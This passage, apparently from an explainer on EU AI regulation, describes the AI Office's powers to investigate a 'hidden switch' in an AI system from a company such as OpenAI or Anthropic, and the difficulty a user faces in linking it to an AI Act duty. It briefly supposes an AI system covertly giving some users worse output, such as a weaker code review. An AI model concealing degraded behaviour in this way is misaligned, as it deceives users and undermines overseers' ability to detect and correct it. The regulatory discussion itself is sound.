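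A regulator is better placed than a user to investigate a hidden switch. Where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the AI Office generally supervises the system. It can order the company to give access to the system, explain how it works and keep relevant documents. It can also act on a complaint. These powers are for enforcing the AI Act, so a user would have to connect the switch to a duty in it, such as the ban on intimate images or the rules for high-risk systems, and a programmer who only got a worse code review would struggle to do that.
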